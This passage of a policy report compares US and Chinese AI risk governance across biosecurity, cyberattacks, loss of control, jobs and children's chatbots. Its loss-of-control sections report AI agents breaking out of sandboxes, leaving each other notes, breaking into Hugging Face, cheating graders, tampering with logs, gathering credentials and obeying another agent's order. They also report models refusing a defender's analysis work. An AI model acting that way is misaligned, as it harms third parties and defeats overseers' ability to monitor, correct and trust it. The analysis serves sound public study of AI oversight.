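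China also regulates biological risks outside its AI policy. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, covers laboratory safety, bioterrorism and biological weapons, whether or not AI is involved. China therefore no longer ignores AI-assisted biology, but there is little public evidence that its regulators check models for this risk. This gap is more serious than it would be if Chinese companies kept their models private, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

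### Suspicion of each other's research

Zhao thinks China underrates biological risk but overestimates American military biotechnology, a view that mainly concerns states. He said at the 2023 panel that many Chinese biosecurity experts sincerely believe Russia's claim that the United States used laboratories in Ukraine and elsewhere to develop biological weapons. The Pentagon did fund disease laboratories in Ukraine, but United Nations officials said they knew of no weapons programme there.

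Chinese suspicion has a long history. During the Second World War, Japan's Unit 731 killed thousands of people in China through biological experiments and attacks, and the United States later gave its leaders immunity in return for their data. In 1952, China accused American forces of germ warfare in Korea. Soviet documents published in 1998 suggest that the evidence for this accusation was fabricated.

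The State Department, for its part, has said for years that some Chinese research raises concerns about compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Neither country can easily prove that it complies, because the convention has no inspection system. The United States rejected a proposed one in 2001, and China often brings this up.

A recent case shows how easily outsiders can mistake ordinary research for a weapons programme. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of the company's models that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Five cases involved biology. In one, a group linked to a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for work that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily or cause more harm. In another, a scientist in a country where Anthropic blocks Claude spent weeks working on adapting bird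 flu to spread between people.

Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* put the most alarming interpretation in its headline, qualified by "possible". Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could tell from the report whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. All the pathogens were existing threats to public health, and the US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. Some of the researchers had hidden their location, but they may have been doing secret weapons work or just wanted the best available tool.

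Chinese analysts face the same problem when they read about the Pentagon's disease research. If they assume the worst and Beijing responds with similar work, American analysts will take that as confirmation of their own suspicions. Zhao's claim is therefore plausible, but it rests on one expert's contacts. There is no public survey of what Chinese officials believe, and outsiders cannot easily tell sincere belief from propaganda.

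The cases also show the limits of one company's safeguards. When Claude refused to help with the chikungunya application, the group took its request to a model with weaker protections. Anthropic did not name that model or say whether it had answered.

### Laboratory accidents

Drexel worries more about laboratory leaks than about weapons. At the same panel, he described China's laboratory safety record as "pretty dramatic" and said that biological risk between the two countries needed much more study. He went further in *Don't fear AI-driven "biosurveillance," experts say* (Heath, 2024), saying that all the most severe risks from man-made biological agents "are related to China". He blamed a long history of rushed, state-led attempts to overtake other countries.

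Drexel gave two main examples, and both are accurate with some qualifications. The first was that SARS, the virus behind the 2003 epidemic, had leaked four times from a Beijing laboratory. In 2004, four researchers at China's National Institute of Virology caught SARS, two in February and two in the spring. One of the spring cases, a student, infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected others. The spring outbreak infected nine people before health workers stopped it. That makes four leaks if each researcher's infection is counted, or two if each episode is. Laboratory workers in Singapore and Taiwan also caught SARS in 2003.

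The second example was in Lanzhou, in northwest China. In the summer of 2019, a factory that made animal vaccines used expired disinfectant, and its exhaust carried live *Brucella* bacteria over the surrounding area. More than 10,000 people tested positive, and the authorities took more than a year to disclose the full number of infections. This was one of the largest known releases, but it came from a factory rather than a research laboratory, and it posed no danger of a pandemic because brucellosis rarely spreads from person to person.

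Other countries have had serious accidents too:

- In 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox from a university laboratory and became the last person known to die of the disease.
- In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat for more than a decade.
- In 2014, dozens of workers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax after a laboratory failed to kill its samples properly.
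- In 2015, the Pentagon admitted that an army laboratory had been sending out live anthrax by mistake for years. The samples had reached more than 190 laboratories.

Drexel acknowledged that Western countries account for most of the 60 to 70 recorded exposures to highly contagious pathogens between 1975 and 2016. He attributed this to better reporting, and thought that outsiders hear only about Chinese accidents too large to hide. This is plausible, since American laboratories that handle the most dangerous agents must report every release, and Chinese officials often have reasons to conceal disasters. But it also makes the claim hard to test, because a short list of Chinese accidents could reflect either good safety or poor reporting, and there are no reliable figures for how much risky work each country does.

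The record supports Drexel's view that accidents in China deserve more study. It does not show that China is responsible for all the most severe risks, or that accidents are a larger danger than deliberate attacks. No public estimate compares these two dangers for China.

### The dispute over COVID-19

Estimates of the risk from laboratory accidents depend heavily on where COVID-19 came from. If the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, a single accident led to more than seven million officially recorded deaths, far more than any known biological attack has caused. The recent accidents that scientists have confirmed were much smaller, so the risk looks lower if the virus came from an animal.

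Scientists and intelligence agencies have not settled how the COVID-19 pandemic began. In January 2025, the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely than a natural one, but with low confidence. That June, an advisory group to the World Health Organization found that the available evidence pointed towards spread from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not provided information the group had requested.

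The two governments have been far less cautious. A White House web page launched in April 2025 presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of the virus. A Chinese government white paper published the same month suggests that the virus may have appeared in the United States first. Chinese officials have also repeatedly called for an investigation of Fort Detrick, an American army base with a biodefence laboratory.

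This makes even routine talks about laboratory safety difficult. A Chinese official who admits to a minor leak may seem to support the American account of the pandemic. American agencies also have something to lose, because the US National Institutes of Health helped fund research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The dispute has also drawn American attention to other countries' laboratories. In May 2025, Trump stopped federal funding in China and other "countries of concern" for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful or transmissible. More than a year later, Gounder still listed the rules for such research in the United States among the gaps in federal policy.

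AI-assisted terrorism is easier for the two governments to discuss than a laboratory accident, because neither has to admit a mistake. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who spent seven years in unofficial US-China talks on AI, lists biological risks among the two sides' shared concerns. Responding to an accident together would require more trust, because the country where it happened would have to tell its rival within days. Zhao fears that China would have even less incentive to share information in the next pandemic than it did during COVID-19.

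## Cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI

An AI model can help with every stage of a cyberattack because a hacker needs only a computer, whereas a biological attacker needs a laboratory and practical skill. The model can search software for flaws, write code to exploit them, and use stolen passwords to move from one machine to the next. Defenders can use the same models to find the flaws first, but a repair protects only the organisations that install it.

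AI also makes it cheap to keep trying. In remarks translated in ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, Zhou Hongyi, a founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, points out that an AI agent never gets tired. Its first ten thousand attempts can fail as long as the last one works. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

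1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. A human team that gives up after 200 attempts has a 2% chance of breaking in, while AI agents that make 50,000 attempts have a 99% chance. Real attempts are not independent. One good defence may stop them all, but agents can learn from each failure.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, distinguishes three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Milder failures are much easier to observe than the most extreme case, in which AI permanently takes power from people, but public debate often jumps to that case.

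The two hazards overlap when an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack. TC260 lists this risk separately in the 2026 version of its safety framework. The committee describes an agent that oversteps the rules while working on a legitimate task and starts an attack by itself. It says that in severe cases this could cause large-scale security incidents without warning.

### Washington's alarm about hacking

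In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of its sandbox, an isolated test computer, and reached the internet. The model e-mailed one of the company's researchers, according to ChinaTalk, and Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public.

In June, the White House ordered a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the best American models up to 30 days before release. The Commerce Department went much further on 12 June, when it used export controls to block foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports. This forced Anthropic to withdraw both models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About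 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the United States now licenses models in practice.

These actions are better evidence of Washington's priorities than a count of documents. The administration had presented its policy as voluntary, yet it took two leading products off the market. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) attributes the dispute over their release to general safety and national security concerns, but the voluntary tests that followed in August measure hacking ability. The federal government seems to have made no comparable intervention over jobs, biology or loss of control.

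How much the withdrawal helped depends on how soon other models catch up. According to Axios, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) gives a similar figure for models anyone can download. RANE, however, describes GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, about a tenth of a six-month lead. A withdrawal of that length might delay some attackers, but it also prevents defenders from using the models.

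### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose platform hosts more than two million AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release.

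OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. But the agents could all reach one shared service, which they needed to install software. They left notes for each other there, then exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet. Their search for answers to the test led them to Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first note for other agents |
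| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI rebuilds the shared service, and agents set up a new message board |
| 10–12 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials and break into the company's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
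| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects the activity, begins stopping the tests and discloses its role |

The agents seldom gave up on a task, even when it seemed impossible. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating, but they had read the test's published grading code and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents' attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

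Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated separately. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised channel. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer, partly by tampering with logs. METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack.

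OpenAI's records show that some agents called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. This contradicts ChinaTalk's claim that none of the agents considered their activities unethical, but not its claim that none alerted a human. Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after a second agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, treating that order as permission.

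The tests ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the normal ChatGPT setup, the models' tendency to compromise the company's infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also calculated that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This may overstate the system's effectiveness, because OpenAI had improved it with hindsight.

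The missed warnings are harder for outsiders to judge. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the June alert and reports that the agents also got into other companies' systems. But OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June, as well as 19 July, when agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

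### What governments did next

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused a form of training on its newest models. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

American authorities mostly used existing law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

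The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that the European Commission asked the two companies how they test and contain their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Since August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers tests like OpenAI's.

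China had already begun writing rules for agents. Guidelines from May 2026 require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and leave the final decision to users, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). On 30 July, MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reported draft requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. OpenAI had disclosed its role in the break-in only nine days earlier, so the drafting had probably started before the break-in happened. By contrast, the warning in TC260's September framework about models that escape from tests probably reflects the break-in.

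None of the three governments' policies would clearly have covered a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The American framework gives officials access to a model shortly before release, China's binding rules on generative AI apply to public services, and the EU's research exemption may protect internal tests. California's SB 53 is a partial exception, because its duties extend to models that developers use internally. But the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the July break-in did far less harm than that.

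### How Chinese officials and companies responded to hacking models

Chinese officials have treated American hacking models as a threat and China's own advanced models as assets to protect. State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. Two months earlier, officials had met Chinese AI companies to discuss restricting exports of advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones.

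The motive for these restrictions is unclear. RANE reports that officials considered making the theft or leak of model technology a national security offence, which suggests they worried about losing technology as well as about misuse. By late October, China had new AI export controls, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* concluded that they would not end open-weight models.

Chinese companies have taken precautions too. In August, Z.ai warned that its new GLM-5.3 model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tested the model in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of hacking. A delay gives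 defenders a head start, but the company cannot take the weights back once they are public.

Moonshot, another Chinese company, tried to make the model itself less capable of hacking. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of the improvement over its predecessor. Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to preserve.

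The choice still makes sense for an open-weight model. Users can remove safeguards more easily than they can restore missing knowledge, which requires collecting the material and training the model on it. Moonshot accepted a lower score on a test that some customers, including defenders, care about. Its decision shows that a Chinese company may act on this risk even when no published rule limits hacking ability.

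### Rivals, criminals and accidents

Each country's security establishment often talks about attacks by the other. *Red Lines* (2026), from CNAS, the American think tank where Drexel worked, calls advanced Chinese AI a "serious and growing threat" to US national security. Chen Yixin's article makes a similar claim about American models. Both fears have some basis. In October 2025, Beijing accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time. A month later, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations.

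But criminals and other countries can harm both the US and China. In 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals as well as Chinese universities and petrol stations. Its makers, whom Washington identified as North Korean, used a hacking tool stolen from the National Security Agency. In 2023, a criminal gang attacked the American arm of China's largest bank, ICBC, and disrupted trading in US government bonds. AI did not cause either incident, but it could give more people the skill to carry out similar attacks.

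Technical bodies in China pay attention to AI-assisted cyberattacks by amateurs. TC260 warns that people may soon need only ordinary language to launch complex attacks. The research institute CAICT tested 15 coding models from three Chinese developers for, among other things, how often amateurs could get complete attack code from them. It rated two of the models as high risk, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. American tests of models' hacking ability are also relevant to both espionage and crime. The criticism that each country considers only the threat from its rival therefore applies more to political rhetoric than to technical work.

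Accidents are more likely to be neglected. A test of hacking ability measures whether a model can break into a system, but the July incident also depended on whether the model would do so without being asked. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) observes that Washington and Beijing spent the week of OpenAI's disclosure arguing about whose models other countries should use, while the most important news was what a model had done. No public estimate separates the damage expected from governments, criminals and accidents. Even the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues grouped cyberattacks with weapons and mass harm.

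Precautions against attackers can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face asked leading American models to analyse records of the July attack, the models refused because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports American fears that such refusals will drive customers to Chinese companies. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who treat the episode as an argument for China's open approach.

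The Chinese model, GLM-5.2, probably did less than the headlines suggest. Hugging Face seems to have used it mostly to work out afterwards what had happened. A Hugging Face employee said the model had helped to contain the attack quickly, but ChinaTalk cites the writer Dwarkesh Patel, who read both investigations and found no evidence that open models had provided significant defence during the attack.

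### From fringe worry to leaders' speeches

For decades, mainly science fiction writers and a small group of researchers discussed the possibility that AI might escape human control. It became a mainstream political issue in the United States in 2023. In May, hundreds of scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction from AI, and in October, Biden issued an executive order that covered models that could evade human oversight. After Trump revoked the order, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

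American companies kept working on the problem. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind extended its safety framework in September 2025 to models that might resist being shut down. A year later, when Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, the Straits Times ran a headline describing Trump as brushing off "AI doomsaying".

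In China, concern about losing control of AI first emerged in technical committees. In its first framework, in September 2024, the committee TC260 said no one could rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), one of China's seven most senior leaders warned at Davos in January 2025 about unrestrained competition in AI. In September 2025, TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle of its framework. The Straits Times reports that an official commentary linked the principle to threats to human survival.

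At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems to ensure that AI is "always under human control", according to the text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, identifies the speech as Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. Xi spoke four days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, so the disclosure cannot explain why he raised the subject.

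Arcesati doubts that Xi meant quite what Western safety researchers mean. In Chinese policy, "controllability" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In an essay published in the Party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech, human control included preserving human judgement. Writing in the same forum as Arcesati, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers another explanation. Chinese leaders could treat the safety of advanced models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind. Now that these models are close to the frontier, Lu argues, Beijing has more reason to worry and more to gain abroad from appearing responsible.

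### Whether loss of control gets too much attention

Critics have long called loss of control speculative. Until recently, most of the evidence came from tests in which researchers tempted a model to misbehave. Companies may also gain from the warnings, which make their products sound powerful and could lead to rules that smaller competitors struggle to meet. A Chinese state media commentary, translated by ChinaTalk, accuses Anthropic of presenting commercial competition as a safety issue. Others fear that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms people already suffer, although Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this in their experiments on public opinion.

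The argument that this risk is neglected depends on how bad the worst outcome would be. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median experienced forecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. With about eight billion people alive, even the lower figure implies some 30 million expected deaths, or about 390,000 a year. Yet Hung and colleagues found that few federal documents mention AI that pursues its own goals.

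On either forecast, the risk looks neglected in federal policy, unless almost nothing can reduce it. But the forecasts include extinction through deliberate misuse, predate today's models, and have no track record. Someone who puts the chance at a thousandth of 0.38% would expect about 390 deaths a year and could reasonably say the risk gets too much attention.

The July incident weakens the claim that loss of control is purely speculative. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or set up the opportunity to tempt them. OpenAI also found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and begun collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Safety theorists have long predicted this kind of behaviour, because such resources help with almost any goal.

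The incident does not show that the agents wanted power or tried to survive. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The agents were pursuing a test score, and OpenAI had told them to hack something, with weaker safeguards than usual. The company was able to stop the tests once it understood what was happening. The incident is therefore much better evidence that agents can do serious unauthorised harm than that they could permanently escape control.

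The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute. Whatever the risk of human extinction, agents that exceed their permissions probably got too little attention before July, because OpenAI had several warnings and the precautions it later tested seem to work well.

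### What Chinese laboratories test and publish

China's official statements on loss of control now go further than most of what its companies publish. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from China.

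Chinese companies that have not published frameworks may still test their models. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised in December 2024 to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies* notes that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models' ability to hack and to copy themselves, but has not published the results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how demanding the tests were or what the company would do if a model failed.

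State-backed testing has a similar problem. CAICT's safety benchmark includes questions about a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity, but its update for early 2025 reported only on hallucinations, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Such questions are also a weak test of behaviour, because a model could deny wanting power and still break out of a sandbox to finish a task.

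China's emergency planning is more developed for responding to AI incidents than for preventing them. TC260's 2025 guidelines set out procedures for responding to AI incidents and recommend automated monitoring, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that they mention frontier risks only briefly. *Frontier Safety Policies* proposes that China require safety frameworks like those in California. These would fit the first two stages of China's existing emergency system, prevention and early warning.

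The Shanghai AI Lab's framework already takes this approach to hacking and loss of control. When a model approaches a "yellow line", developers are supposed to add protection and oversight. If it crosses a "red line", they may have to restrict its development or release.

More recent evidence is mixed. Concordia AI, which runs its own tests of frontier models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its measures of risk had risen severalfold. In October, it described a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from cheating to earn rewards. Such cheating was a main cause of the break-in at Hugging Face.

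American companies publish more, but OpenAI's published framework did not prevent the July incident. The company did not run its best monitoring on the tests that went wrong. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises another leading framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. Still, other developers can learn from OpenAI's long account of its failure. No Chinese laboratory seems to have published a comparable account, and outside researchers reported Kimi K3's escape. The small number of known Chinese incidents is therefore poor evidence that such incidents are rare in China.

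## Jobs, children, privacy and surveillance

Critics often say that fear of catastrophe and rivalry with China leave governments little time for the harm AI already does. In September 2024, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke complained in the Taipei Times that the United States had no federal AI regulation and that its lawmakers had done little about deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs. She pointed out that China already required labels on digitally altered content. The rules both countries have made since 2024 are better evidence of what governments do than the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, which measured only public opinion.

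### Jobs

AI can reduce employment through layoffs or reduced hiring. Reduced hiring is harder to notice because nobody loses a job. It mostly affects young people, who usually start with the routine tasks that AI models do well.

In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found signs that AI was reducing employment among young workers, using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The Yale Budget Lab looked at the whole workforce and found no clear disruption.

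Both findings could be right. If young people in exposed occupations made up 2% of workers, a 13% fall among them would cut total employment by about a quarter of 1%, which is hard to see in national statistics. But the data in both studies end in 2025, before the AI agents of 2026, so they are a poor guide to the next few years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and accused companies and governments of playing down the danger. His company sells the technology, and the payroll data neither confirm his forecast nor rule it out.

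Beijing has made AI's effect on jobs a national priority. The government's annual work report and its five-year employment plan both cover it, according to Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026). On 23 October 2026, the State Council's General Office issued guidelines with 18 tasks, including early warning of job losses and a mechanism to assess the employment risks of adopting AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) adds that the guidelines favour using AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and managing the pace of adoption in labour-intensive industries.

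The guidelines only encourage companies to warn staff before a large AI rollout, but China's ordinary labour law requires 30 days' notice of mass layoffs and limits the grounds for dismissal. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, a company dismissed a map-data worker after automating the task with AI. Arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own choice. Caixin Global still says that China's AI rules deal less well with job losses than with misuse or technical failure, and calls for linking them more closely to labour law.

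In the United States, the 2025 AI Action Plan calls for the Labor Department to study AI's effects on jobs and support retraining, but requires nothing of employers. An older federal law requires larger companies to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, whatever the cause. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed in November 2025 that large companies also report layoffs caused by AI. In their count, Hung and colleagues likewise found few federal documents with clear measures on jobs.

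Washington gives jobs less official attention than Beijing does, but without a reliable estimate of future job losses, nobody can tell whether that is too little. China's evidence is also weak. Xinhua cites a 789% rise in AI-related job postings on one recruitment platform, but that figure doesn't count jobs lost and may reflect a low starting point.

Cai Fang, a prominent Chinese economist, told a conference that AI's effect on employment was highly uncertain and that governments should prepare before they see it, Yicai Global reports. That is a good argument for better monitoring and unemployment insurance, which are useful even if job losses have another cause. It is a weaker argument for slowing AI adoption in labour-intensive industries, because that would give up productivity gains if the fears of job losses proved wrong.

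### Children and AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that acts as a friend, partner or fictional character over many conversations. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that some experts argue its human-like manner and memory for personal details encourage users to form emotional bonds with it. A suicidal teenager who forms such a bond may confide in a chatbot that agrees with them instead of getting them help.

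A July 2025 study by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which Nolan cites, found that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and that over half used them regularly. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, of all ages, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that came to about 1.2 million people a week.

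These figures measure how many people might be at risk, not how many AI harms. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already suicidal, and some may get comfort or good advice from it. Because most American teenagers have tried an AI companion, most of those who died by suicide would probably have tried one even if companions had no effect. No public estimate separates these effects, so there is no basis for saying that the risk gets too much or too little attention overall.

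*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) warns lawmakers against "moral panic" and argues that many bills copy age checks and bans that failed on social media. It favors parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies.

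China has one set of national rules for human-like AI interactive services, which took effect on 15 July 2026 (Science and Technology Daily, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the draft as a significant move beyond content control towards wider social risks. The table compares the final rules with American state laws. It draws on Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) for the Chinese rules and mainly on MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) for the state laws.

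| Subject | China's national rules | American state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Minors | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent under 14 for other companions; a special mode with time limits | Most restrict sexual content and emotional manipulation; some require age checks |
| Reminders | Notice that the user is talking to AI; prompts every two hours for users who seem dependent | Usually every three hours, for minors or for everyone; hourly for minors in a few states |
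| Suicidal users | Provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Provider must refer the user to a crisis service |
| Checks before launch | Safety assessment filed with the provincial regulator | Generally none |
| Penalties | Suspension of the service; fines of up to about $30,000 | Vary; California lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

China's rules are stricter on most points. The fines are trivial for a large company, but the power to suspend a service is a much stronger threat. The article that bans encouraging suicide also bans a long list of political content, so a provider that fears suspension has to watch for both.

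Both countries' rules on AI companions may fail to cover general-purpose assistants. China's rules exclude work and study tools that do not offer continuing emotional interaction, and most of the American laws exempt products whose main purpose is not companionship. Yet the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, which many people use for homework. OpenAI denies that its product was responsible.

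The number of American chatbot laws depends on the definition. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted 11 states with such laws in June 2026. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 enacted laws in 15 states, including narrow ones such as a Maine law that only requires telling users they are talking to a machine.

Congress has been slower. In June 2026, the House passed the KIDS Act 267 to 117. The bill would require parental controls for chatbots and let states keep stricter rules, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee later advanced four rival proposals and that several senators have called the House package "toothless".

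Protecting children can reduce everyone's privacy. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote that the House bill would push services to work out who is a teenager, probably with identity documents, face scans or records of what users do. China's rules create the same problem more directly, because they require providers to identify minors.

### The Character.AI lawsuits and bankruptcy

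Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021, lets people create and talk to chatbot characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, had sexualised conversations with a chatbot playing a Game of Thrones character before dying by suicide. His mother sued the company and Google in 2024. Other families also sued, including one that said a chatbot had encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that murdering parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

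The lawsuits seem to have changed Character.AI's behaviour before any companion law did. In October 2025, the company announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. California's companion law took effect the following January, the same month that Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several of the cases. Nolan reports that the court filings contained no admission of liability. The settlement therefore left open whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

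In October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). Forty attorneys general soon warned that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

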